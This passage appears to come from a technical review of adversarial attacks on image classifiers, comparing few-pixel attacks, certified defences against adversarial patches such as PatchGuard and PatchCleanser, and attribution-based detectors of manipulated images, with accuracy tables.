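| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, version by Salman and others | Faint changes | 16.9% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, version by Wong and others | Faint changes | 14.8% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Faint changes | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| XCiT-S12 (a transformer) | Faint changes | 42.9% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

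With 20 altered pixels, the three ResNet-50 networks did about equally well. With 50 or 100, the two adversarially trained versions did slightly better than the ordinary one. The table also counts photographs that a network mislabeled before any attack as errors. Adversarial training usually causes more of these errors, so the table may understate its benefit. The protection is still small, because after changes to 50 pixels, or 0.1% of a 224 × 224 photograph, both adversarially trained networks labeled only about 6% of the photographs correctly.

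The transformer did much better, but the comparison includes no XCiT with ordinary training, so the difference could come from the transformer's design, its training, or both.

Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 5.0% of photographs correctly after five pixels were changed and 0.1% after ten were changed. Five networks trained against faint changes classified 2.6% to 7.4% correctly after 20 pixels were changed. One of these, also a ResNet-18, scored 3.8%, somewhat better than the ordinary network did with half as many pixels changed. Other differences in its training may also have helped.

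Lunk and colleagues found that training against changes of limited Euclidean distance doesn't make gradients sparser. If sparse gradients were the main cause of few-pixel weakness, networks trained this way should do clearly better against few-pixel changes than networks trained against faint changes. Two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks allow this comparison, because both networks in each pair came from the same research group and had the same design. With 20 altered pixels, the ResNet-18 pair scored 4.2% after training against faint changes and 3.9% after Euclidean training. The larger WideResNet pair scored 2.6% and 6.2% respectively, so only that pair fits the prediction.

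The linear example in the previous section doesn't rule out these results. It compared weight vectors of equal length, so a classifier that used fewer pixels had to give each one a larger weight. Adversarial training can make a gradient both sparser and smaller, so even its largest values may be smaller than before. The example also assumed that the effect of a large change is proportional to its size, which isn't true of these networks.

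### Training against few-pixel changes

A network can learn to withstand few-pixel changes much better if it trains on them. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with basic adversarial training reached 84.5% accuracy on clean photographs and 36.2% after changes to 20 pixels. A method that also trained the network to give similar outputs for the clean and altered photographs reached 89.8% and 61.7%. These networks process the whole image and have no built-in limit on how much each region can contribute.

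Such figures are upper limits, because a better attack may find changes that earlier ones missed. For networks trained in these two ways, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured 35.2% and 61.3% with three existing attacks. Adding its own attack lowered the figures to 31.9% and 56.3%, still far above the 3.8% for the ResNet-18 trained against faint changes. Both papers test these networks only on few-pixel changes, so we can't tell whether the gain reduced their resistance to faint ones.

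Training against few-pixel changes is also harder than training against faint ones. Averaging two changes that each alter every pixel by at most 0.1 gives another change within that limit. But if the limit is 20 altered pixels, averaging two changes that alter separate sets of 20 pixels gives a change that alters 40. A search for the worst allowed change therefore can't move smoothly from one candidate to another. A tiny adjustment to the network can also change which pixels are worst to alter, so the training goal changes abruptly.

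Training a network on photographs altered by a quick one-step search can fail badly. A network that Zhong and colleagues trained this way correctly labelled 77.5% of clean photographs and 90.4% of those altered by the one-step search, but 0.0% under a full attack. The pixel positions from the one-step search were poor, and adjusting the size of the changes didn't help.

Softening the labels, balancing the error on clean and altered photographs, and adding random noise improved one-step training. With these changes, it took 50 minutes and reached 63.0% accuracy on photographs with 20 altered pixels. The best slower method reached 65.5% but took more than five hours.

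The approach also works on larger photographs, but training takes much longer. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, basic training against few-pixel changes took 325 hours on one graphics processor. The resulting ResNet-34 labelled 86.2% of clean photographs correctly, and 61.2% after changes to 200 pixels. Choosing among 100 classes is easier than choosing among all thousand, so these results aren't directly comparable with those in the ImageNet table.

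## Can many local votes withstand a tampered region?

Local votes can withstand a tampered region if it is small, the defender knows its maximum size, and no single vote can outweigh the rest. The defender can then prove for individual pictures that no patch of that size can change the label. Proofs based on local votes cover about 87% of the pictures in an easy ten-class collection but only about 26% of ImageNet photographs. Defences that hide parts of the picture from a whole-image classifier now provide such proofs for more than 60% of ImageNet photographs.

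### How many regions can a patch touch?

In a BagNet, a patch can change only the scores of regions that it overlaps. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) counts these regions and bases a defence on the count. Along one side of the image, a region r pixels wide can overlap a patch p pixels wide from p + r − 1 starting positions. If regions start every s pixels, the patch overlaps at most (p + r − 1)/s of them, rounded up.

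With 17-pixel regions starting every 8 pixels, a 32-pixel patch overlaps at most 48/8 = 6 regions along each side, or 36 in all. A 224-pixel picture has 26 × 26 = 676 regions, so the patch covers 2% of the pixels and overlaps at most 5% of the regions. With 33-pixel regions, the same patch overlaps at most 64 of 576, or 11%. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the receptive field is wider than the picture, so a small patch can affect most of the values in the final grid.

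Xiang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of each picture. On ImageNette, the share of cells in the final grid that pointed to a wrong class rose from 15.3% to 56.4%, but the network's final label was wrong for 99.1% of the pictures. The patches created extremely large scores for the wrong class, which dominated the average. Using small regions doesn't prevent this, because one region with a score of 10,000 can still outweigh the other 675 regions in a plain BagNet.

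The count also depends on the patch being in one piece. A single pixel can lie in up to nine of these overlapping regions, so changing 81 well-placed pixels, less than 0.2% of the picture, can alter all 676 regions, while changing the 1,024 pixels of the square patch alters only 36.

### From a count to a certificate

Suppose the classifier limits each region's score for each class to between 0 and 1. In each region that the patch touches, an attacker can lower the right class's score by at most 1 and raise a wrong class's score by at most 1. If a 32-pixel patch touches 36 regions, it can shrink the gap between the two classes' totals by at most 72. If "cat" has a total of 300 and no other class has more than 220, the gap is at least 80, so no 32-pixel patch can change the label.

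The actual scores often allow a tighter bound. If the 36 regions under the patch gave "cat" 10 points and "dog" 30, the attacker can remove at most 10 points from "cat" and add at most 6 to "dog", which narrows the gap by at most 16. A block of 6 × 6 regions fits into the grid in 21 × 21 = 441 places, so a computer can check every one.

Clipped BagNet, an earlier defence, replaces each raw score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. A raw score of 20 becomes 0, a score of 60 becomes 0.96, and a score of 10,000 becomes 1, so raising a score far above 60 barely helps an attacker. Each touched region can give a wrong class a lead of at most 2 points over the right class, or 72 in total. The certificate therefore holds if the right class leads by more than 72 points in the untouched regions.

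### Removing the strongest block

Clipping limits the weight of false evidence, while PatchGuard tries to remove that evidence entirely. For each class, PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero, drops the 6 × 6 block of regions with the highest total, and adds up the remaining scores. It then picks the class with the highest sum.

Suppose the regions outside the patch give "stop" 100 points and "speed limit" 60. The attacker erases all evidence for "stop" under the patch and adds 500 points for "speed limit" there. Plain addition gives "speed limit" 560 points and "stop" 100. PatchGuard drops the strongest block for each class. "Speed limit" loses the 500 points and falls to 60, while "stop" loses, say, 25 points and still wins with 75. If the attacker adds only 20 points and a genuine "speed limit" block elsewhere has 22, PatchGuard drops the genuine block, which leaves "speed limit" with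 60 + 20 − 22 = 58.

No attack can leave the wrong class with more points than it had outside the patch. The right class can lose points twice, first to the attacker and then to PatchGuard's own masking. PatchGuard certifies a picture if the right class still wins after both losses for every possible position of the patch.

The table gives accuracy on clean pictures and certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the defence provably labels correctly under any patch of the stated size. De-randomized smoothing, another earlier defence, classifies narrow strips of the picture and gives each strip one vote.

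| Classifier | ImageNette, 2% patch | ImageNet, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 99.6% / none | 76.1% / none | 97.0% / none |
| BagNet, no defence | 95.9% / none | 56.5% / none | 85.4% / none |
| Clipped BagNet | 94.9% / 60.9% | 49.5% / 7.1% | 84.2% / 9.3% |
| De-randomized smoothing | 92.1% / 79.1% | 44.4% / 14.0% | 83.9% / 56.2% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 95.0% / 86.7% | 54.6% / 26.0% | 83.9% / 47.3% |
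| PatchGuard with strips | 92.1% / 79.9% | 43.6% / 15.7% | 84.6% / 57.7% |

Masking lowers BagNet's clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. The local design itself lowers clean accuracy far more, by almost 20 points on ImageNet, and certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. PatchGuard's lead over Clipped BagNet comes partly from masking and partly from training, because PatchGuard's training took the certificate into account, while Clipped BagNet's was conventional.

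Smaller regions overlap the patch less often but contain less evidence. On ImageNette with a 2% patch, regions 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide gave certified accuracies of 82.8%, 86.7% and 86.0%. PatchGuard with BagNet takes 16.6 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 11.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 388 for de-randomized smoothing.

### Finding objects that a patch hides

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture, and a patch can make it miss one, such as a pedestrian. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary object detector alongside a BagNet that maps where objects seem to be. If the map shows a cluster of evidence that no box covers, the system raises an alarm. If there is a box where the map shows nothing, the system accepts the box. Objects that the BagNet misses therefore do no harm on clean pictures, where performance falls by less than 1%.

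DetectorGuard adapts the idea of Clipped BagNet by setting negative region scores to zero, with no upper limit. The lower limit is enough to defend against hiding attacks, because an attacker trying to erase evidence can reduce a touched region's score only to zero. If the untouched regions still form a cluster, the system will either detect part of the object or raise an alarm. This is weaker than guaranteeing a correct label, and an attacker can still set off false alarms by faking evidence.

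### Voting on scattered pixels

Counting regions gives little protection if the attacker can alter scattered pixels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, instead classify many random subsets of the pixels and take a vote. This is randomized ablation. If each subset keeps k of d pixels and the attacker alters ρ of them, the share of subsets that contain an altered pixel is

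1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For an MNIST digit with 45 of its 784 pixels kept and 8 altered, the share is about 38%. The attacker can change the votes of only those subsets, so a class with more than about 88% of the votes keeps a majority.

The number of pixels kept has a large effect:

| Pixels kept | Subsets touched by 8 altered pixels | Votes needed for a certificate | Accuracy on clean digits |
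|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 55% | about 32% |
| 45 | 38% | 88% | about 97% |
| 100 | 67% | impossible | not given |

With subsets of 5 pixels, the certificate is easy to get, but the classifier is usually wrong. With subsets of 100, the attacker can alter pixels in most of them, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough for a certificate.

The network must also distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi give it two numbers per pixel, the brightness and 1 minus the brightness. A black pixel is (0, 1), a white one is (1, 0), and a hidden one is (0, 0).

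When it kept 45 pixels, the method certified more than half of the MNIST digits against changes to 8 pixels. A concurrent method that used random noise reached a median of 4 pixels. On ImageNet, the medians were 16 pixels for the first method and 1 for the second. Actual attacks on the MNIST classifier had to alter a median of 31 pixels, so the certificate may understate the classifier's resistance. Because the classifier samples subsets of pixels instead of trying them all, the guarantee holds only with a stated high probability.

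Feature partition aggregation, a method by Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd, avoids the sampling by dividing the pixels into separate groups and training one classifier on each group. The classifiers then vote, and each altered pixel can change only one vote. Suppose that 28 classifiers each read 28 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels, and 25 vote "7" and 3 vote "1". Each changed vote narrows the gap of 22 by at most 2, so "7" is certain to win if the attacker alters 10 pixels or fewer. The separate votes provide the redundancy that limits few-pixel attacks. But each voter is a fixed-position classifier, so the pictures must line up.

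These guarantees cover changes anywhere in the picture, but only to a small number of pixels. Sixteen pixels are 0.03% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, while a patch certificate can cover more than a thousand pixels because they are all in one connected region.

### Hiding the patch from a whole-image classifier

A defender can also keep a whole-image classifier and cover up the patch. The difficulty is that its position is unknown. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use a set of square masks large enough and close enough together that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions per side, their formula gives 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. The defence has three steps:

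1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the masked picture. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that led to a minority label, keep it in place, and add every mask in turn as a second one.
3. If all the two-mask labels agree with that minority label, return it. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes a network label a photo of a dog as "cat". Most single masks miss the patch and give "cat", but one hides it and gives "dog". The patch stays hidden when a second mask is added to that one, wherever the second mask goes, so every second label is "dog" and the defence returns "dog". Another first mask may miss the patch and give "fox". One of the second masks will hide the patch and give "dog", so the labels disagree and the defence rejects "fox".

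This always works if the network labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. One mask hides the patch, so an attacker can't make all the first-round labels wrong or get a wrong minority label through the second round. If the majority label is wrong, the right label is in the minority and passes the second round.

With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations to check, counting each mask paired with itself. Each check tests whether the visible pixels are a sufficient pixel set when the rest are set to zero. Passing all 666 guarantees the defended classifier's label whatever the attacker puts in the patch, although none of the checks involves a patch. The network can combine pixels from anywhere in the image, as long as it still recognises the object with any two squares hidden.

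With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch. PatchGuard with BagNet reached 54.6% and 26.0%. The transformer was already a stronger network than BagNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. But PatchCleanser's main advantage is that it can use such a network.

### The best recent results

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three defences on ImageNet against a 32-pixel patch: its own; PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser; and VOT, a voting defence descended from de-randomized smoothing. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures, using a single round of masking.

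| Defence on ImageNet, patch of about 2% | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| MSGreedyCutout | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| CertMask, vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% |

VOT did much better than the original de-randomized smoothing, which scored 44.4% and 14.0%, so voting also benefits from newer networks. Its clean accuracy is still about ten points lower than that of the masking defences. Lyu and colleagues describe MSGreedyCutout as the strongest earlier transformer-based defence.

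CertMask's 75.5% needs more caution because the paper's four theorems cover the placement and number of the masks, but not whether the voting rule returns the right label. The masks are placed so that at least six of them completely hide any possible patch. If the labels disagree and one class appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority label. But if six masks hide the patch and give the right label, and a seventh hides only part of it and also gives the right label, the right class appears seven times. CertMask then returns the majority label, which may be wrong. Until a proof covers such cases, 64.9% is the safer figure for the best certified accuracy.

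A single round can also take a lot of computation. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks used in the test, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser with six masks per side runs the network only 36 times on a clean picture if the labels agree.

### Training a network to tolerate masks

How well a masking defence works can depend heavily on how the network is trained. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies PatchCleanser to two traffic-sign classifiers, against patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. With training on masked images, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

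A network with low certified accuracy can still classify most attacked pictures correctly. Under a real patch attack, the two ordinary networks with PatchCleanser were right 72.8% and 74.6% of the time. They did slightly better without the defence, at 76.1% and 76.6%, because the masks caused errors. Mask-aware training raised the defended accuracy to 80.9% and 85.7%. The attack targeted the undefended network, so an attacker who knew about the defence might cause more errors, though not on the certified pictures.

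### Is this particular picture safe?

Engineers usually compute certified accuracy on clean test images with known labels. This estimates how well a system will resist attacks, but a user who receives a new image doesn't know whether someone has altered it. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends patch defences to images with several labels, also uses its certification procedure only for evaluation.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if a clean picture has the usual masking certificate and a patch then changes the network's label, the patched picture can't get that certificate. The certificate requires the masked and unmasked labels to agree, but a mask that hides the patch brings back the original label. PatchCleanser can still return the right label, although the user gets no proof that the label is safe.

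MRCert solves this by checking combinations of up to four masks. In a test with real 16-pixel patches, it returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures that the attack had made the network misclassify. PatchCURE did so for none. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's share was 24.8%. The extra checks are harder to pass, which explains its lower certified accuracy on clean pictures in the table.

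Such a certificate proves that the system would give the clean picture the same label. If the system misclassifies the clean picture, it can therefore certify a wrong answer. The proof assumes that the picture contains at most one patch.

### When the attacker breaks the assumptions

The defender has to choose a maximum patch size in advance, and it is much safer to guess too high than too low. On ImageNette, setting PatchGuard's maximum to 4.5% when the actual patch was 1% lowered its certified accuracy only from 89.0% to 86.0%. If the patch is larger than the maximum, the guarantee no longer holds. PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks in the earlier example start every 33 pixels, so a patch 33 pixels wide can extend at least one pixel beyond every mask. That exposed strip may not be enough to fool the network, but the proof no longer rules it out.

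The number of votes a patch can affect also depends on its shape. A strip 4 pixels high across a 224-pixel picture contains 896 pixels, fewer than the 32-pixel square, but it can touch 3 × 26 = 78 of BagNet's regions instead of 36. A defender can include such shapes in the calculation, but can then certify fewer pictures. Several patches are even harder to defend against. According to Zhou and colleagues, neither VOT nor PatchCURE can certify any 224-pixel picture against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more.

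Certification also takes time. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, or about 2.4 seconds each, and PatchCleanser took 38 to 40 hours. This matters less if engineers certify only a test set, but certifying incoming pictures with MRCert requires running the checks while the system is in use.

None of these certificates protects against a faint change to the whole picture. Such a change reaches all 676 of BagNet's regions and every random subset of pixels, and a mask would have to cover the entire picture to hide it. Limiting each region's score doesn't help if the change shifts most scores slightly in the same direction. A defence against both tampered regions and faint changes would also need something such as adversarial training or a separate certificate for the faint changes.

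## Can the spread of evidence reveal a manipulated image?

The spread of evidence can reveal some manipulated images, but no single measure of it works for every network, image collection and attack. Two detectors that examine attribution maps caught more than 95% of altered images for most kinds of alteration in their own tests. When other researchers tried a similar signal on other networks or with another kind of map, it sometimes disappeared or reversed. Because manipulated images are rare in most uses, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only about 1% of unaltered images.

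### How much do the pixel scores vary?

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) scores each pixel value by setting it to zero, running the network again and recording how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the score is 0.02, and if it rises, the score is negative. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so mapping the scores for one image takes 3,073 runs of the network, including one on the original image.

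These scores tend to vary more in an altered image than in a clean one. Yang and colleagues measure the variation with the interquartile range:

IQR = Q(0.75) − Q(0.25)

Q(0.25) is the score that marks off the lowest quarter of all the scores, and Q(0.75) marks off the lowest three quarters. An invented example with eight pixels shows how it works:

| Map | Scores | Q(0.25) | Q(0.75) | IQR | Standard deviation |
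|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.60 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Altered | −0.20, −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

One pixel accounts for almost all the evidence in the clean map, while most pixels in the altered map matter a little, some for the label and some against it. The interquartile range is ten times as large for the altered map, but the standard deviation is larger for the clean map because of its single score of 0.60. Yang and colleagues tried both measures on real images. Both worked, and the interquartile range did slightly better.

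The interquartile range ignores extreme scores, which may be a weakness against patches. If a patch covers 2% of the image and holds all the strong evidence, its scores can grow without limit without changing either quartile.

Yang and colleagues suspect that attacks push an image into an unstable region, where deleting almost any pixel shifts the probability. But some attacks continue until the network is very confident of the wrong label, and the output then varies as little as it does for a clean image. ML-LOO therefore also measures how much values in the network's middle layers vary, since these still show signs of uncertainty. A small classifier learns from clean and altered images how to weigh these measurements, so the defender needs samples of an attack in advance.

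The tests covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with six attacks. For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 altered images and their clean originals, and tested it on another 1,000 of each. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught over 95% of the images from most attacks. They also trained it on one attack, which limits the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image, and tested it on others:

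| Attack on CIFAR-10, absent from training | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Few-pixel change | 45% | 99% |
| Small Euclidean change (DeepFool) | 72% | 99% |
| Small Euclidean change (Boundary Attack) | 82% | 99% |
| Faint change, many steps | 21% | 65% |
| Faint change, one step | 4% | 37% |

The detector recognised changes to a few pixels far more often than faint changes, although it was trained on neither. The two false-alarm rates also give very different impressions of the detector.

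In another test, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on altered images with a range of confidence levels. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 97% to 99% of new images that the network mislabelled with high confidence, but only 33% to 34% of those mislabelled with low confidence. DeepFool and the Boundary Attack also produce low-confidence images, because they aim for the smallest change that alters the label, yet the detector in the table caught 99% of them, so the training examples seem to matter as much as the signal.

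### Does the label survive without the highest-scoring pixels?

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, use a different test. They black out the pixels with the highest attribution scores and check whether the label changes. They hypothesize that the wrong label of an altered image depends on a small number of high-scoring pixels, while the right label of a clean image has more support.

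The scores come from integrated gradients, which fades the image in from black, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's original value and black.

| Pictures | Pixels blacked out | Clean pictures that changed label | Altered pictures that changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | top 20% | 19% | 53–72% |
| ImageNet | top 0.4% | 33% | 71–97% |

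A detector that flagged every image whose label changed would therefore flag a fifth of clean digits and a third of clean photographs. Blacking out fewer pixels reduces the false alarms. When only the top 0.1% were blacked out, 18% of clean ImageNet photographs changed label.

Patches gave the clearest result. Jha and colleagues added patches to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed the network's label to "banana" in 347 cases, "toaster" in 376 and "baseball" in 747. When they blacked out the top 0.4% of pixels, the label changed again in 98.1% to 99.7% of these cases. On the 299 × 299 images that this network normally takes, 0.4% is at most 358 pixels. The baseball patch measured 50 × 50 pixels, so blacking out about a seventh as many pixels as the patch contained was usually enough to change the label. Most of the blacked-out pixels lay inside the patches, so the test can also show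 where the manipulation is.

The result is harder to interpret for changes across the whole image, because an altered image that barely crossed into the wrong class may change label after almost any disturbance, whether or not its evidence is concentrated. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack both look for the smallest successful change, and on ImageNet 95% and 97% of their images changed label, compared with 71% to 76% for attacks that made faint changes within a fixed limit. This pattern did not hold on MNIST. Blacking out the same number of random pixels would help to distinguish concentrated evidence from closeness to the class boundary.

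Jha and colleagues also use a theorem to justify testing only the largest set of blacked-out pixels, not the smaller sets within it. The theorem assumes that once hiding some high-scoring pixels changes the label, hiding more will not change it back. Real networks may not behave this way. In the earlier ladybug photograph, the label went from "ladybug" to "newt" and back as more pixels appeared.

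The size of a sufficient pixel set is a related signal, but studies conflict on whether wrong labels go with larger or smaller sets.

### Is the map normal for the class?

A measure such as the interquartile range reduces an attribution map to one number and discards its shape. *ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that uses the shape. If a network labels a picture "shirt", the detector checks whether the picture's attribution map looks like the maps of genuine shirt images.

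ExAD makes five maps of each picture, each with a different attribution method. It has a separate detector for each combination of method and class, so ten classes require 50 detectors. One version of the detector learns from maps of both clean and altered pictures. The other is an autoencoder, which compresses a map and then tries to rebuild it. It trains only on maps of clean pictures, so it should rebuild an unusual map badly, and a large error counts as a sign of manipulation. ExAD flags the picture if any of the five detectors for the predicted class finds signs of manipulation.

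| Pictures | False alarms, trained on clean and altered maps | False alarms, trained on clean maps only | Altered pictures caught, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90% | 0.62% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.08% | 0.85% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95% | 0.82% | 98–100% |

These figures are much better than those of the two earlier methods, but the samples are small. Vardhan and colleagues tested each of six attacks with 100 altered pictures. A detector that misses 3% of such pictures still has about a 5% chance of catching all 100. Two of the attacks also allowed very large changes, of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 of the 255 brightness levels.

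The version that learns from altered pictures generalised fairly well to new attacks. On CIFAR-10, after training on four attacks, it caught 92% of the pictures altered by each of the other two. After training on only one attack, it caught 87% to 100% of the pictures altered by the other five.

### How does the network respond to noise?

*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to an image and measures how much the class scores and the integrated-gradients map change. It uses 5,000 clean images to set a limit for each change, so that 1%, 5% or 10% of clean images fall outside the limits.

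Noise changed the scores of altered digits more than those of clean ones on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it changed the scores of altered photographs less. Bhusal and colleagues think this is because clean photographs often lie close to a boundary between classes, while an attack can push a photograph far past it.

Attacks can leave images either unstable or unusually stable, depending on when they stop. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image near the decision boundary, where small disturbances can change the label again, so instability may reveal the manipulation. An attack that uses its whole perturbation budget can push the image deep inside the wrong class, and unusual stability may then be the clue.

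PASA does not need altered images to set its thresholds. But the researchers chose the amount of noise for each dataset by checking which amount detected altered images best, so the method still depends partly on known attacks. They also give two versions of the decision rule. In one, PASA rejects an image if either measurement fails, and in the other, only if both fail. The second would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

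PASA's detection rate varied widely, even among faint changes. On a ResNet, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 99.1% of ImageNet photographs altered by a many-step attack of size 8/255, but only 3.9% of those altered by a one-step attack of the same size. It performed poorly against changes with a small Euclidean distance, and Bhusal and colleagues say it does not work directly on patches.

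The map does not always add much to the class scores. For a network with one layer, Bhusal and colleagues derive that the change in the map is proportional to the change in the output, so the two carry similar information. In deeper networks, the result depended on the dataset. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the map alone did almost as well as the map and class scores together, while for VGG, an older network, the class scores were the better signal. On ImageNet, combining the two did much better than using either alone.

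### Signals from the whole picture

A detector can also look for signs of tampering in the picture itself, without the attribution map. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, and many faint changes disturb this similarity. Suppose that two neighbours have values of 0.60 and 0.61, and an attacker may change each by 0.03. Raising the first and lowering the second gives 0.63 and 0.58, so the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.05. A program that predicts each pixel from its neighbours would detect the larger gap.

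Principal components, which Yang and colleagues list among the tools of earlier detectors, can pick up the same disturbance. For pairs of similar neighbouring pixels, the strongest component follows their average brightness and the weakest follows their difference. The difference is nearly zero in clean pictures, so even a small change in it stands out. But if the attacker raises both pixels by 0.03, their difference stays at 0.01 and neither check detects the change. Corbino's detector, described earlier, missed a smooth change for the same reason.

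Bhusal and colleagues compared two older detectors that examine the whole picture, MagNet and Feature Squeezing, with PASA and with the interquartile range of an integrated-gradients map. MagNet uses an autoencoder trained to rebuild clean pictures, and flags a picture if the reconstruction error is large. Feature Squeezing blurs the picture or reduces its number of colours, and checks whether the network's output changes.

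The table below shows the average AUC over eleven or more attack settings, most of which change the picture only faintly. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen altered picture than to a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the clean picture usually scores higher.

| Pictures and network | Spread of map scores | PASA | MagNet | Feature Squeezing |
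|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The spread of map scores worked well only on MNIST, and the black background may explain why. Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from black, so a black pixel gets a score of exactly zero. About four fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, which puts both quartiles at zero. A faint change turns many of these pixels dark grey, so their scores are no longer zero. The detector may therefore be detecting grey pixels in the background, which a program could find without running the classifier. Photographs don't have this black background. Scoring only the pixels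 that belong to the digit would test this explanation, which is inferred from the formula.

The comparison is only a partial test of ML-LOO because it used integrated gradients instead of leaving pixels out, and examined only the network's output instead of several layers. Yang and colleagues had found that integrated gradients gave a weaker signal than leaving pixels out.

Feature Squeezing's average scores are low, but its results differ greatly between attacks. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUC was 0.84 against a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that stops as soon as the label changes, and 0.16 against a many-step attack that makes faint changes of 16/255. An AUC of 0.16 means that blurring usually affected the clean pictures more than the altered ones, which would be expected if the attack had pushed the altered pictures far past the decision boundary. Reversing the detector's rule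 would make it work against this attack, but it would then fail against Carlini and Wagner's.

Vardhan and colleagues also compared ExAD with both detectors on CIFAR-10. MagNet caught 76% to 100% of the altered pictures, depending on the attack, and Feature Squeezing caught 51% to 100%. The researchers set the detection limits to allow at most 0.2% false alarms on one set of clean pictures, but the rates were 4.25% and 4.81% on the test pictures, which shows that limits set on one sample can produce more false alarms than expected on another.

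### Why do studies of attribution maps disagree?

In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) reviewed explanation methods for security and tested several on images altered by one many-step attack, using a LeNet on MNIST and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Plain gradients separated clean from altered images, but integrated gradients showed no statistically significant difference between them. Vardhan and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, keeping integrated gradients as one of ExAD's five methods and dropping plain gradients as unacceptable.

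The two results can both hold because the detectors use different information. The review reduced each map to a measure of how much its scores vary, while ExAD's detectors can learn where the high scores normally lie for a class. An attack could move the high scores from the sleeves of a shirt to the background without changing how much the scores vary. An attack could also change how much the scores vary in a noisy gradient map that has no stable shape to learn.

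The review's results with plain gradients depended on the measure used. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of altered images that the detector detects.

| Pictures | Measure of variation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rescaled interquartile range | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| MNIST | Median absolute deviation | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rescaled interquartile range | 90.1% | 82.9% |
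| CIFAR-10 | Median absolute deviation | 99.6% | 93.5% |

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a score from the median score. A high value was treated as a sign of manipulation on MNIST, but a low value was on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues had described greater variation in the scores of altered images as universal, but they scored pixels by leaving them out. A defender therefore can't assume that the same direction, high or low, will indicate manipulation with another dataset or attribution method.

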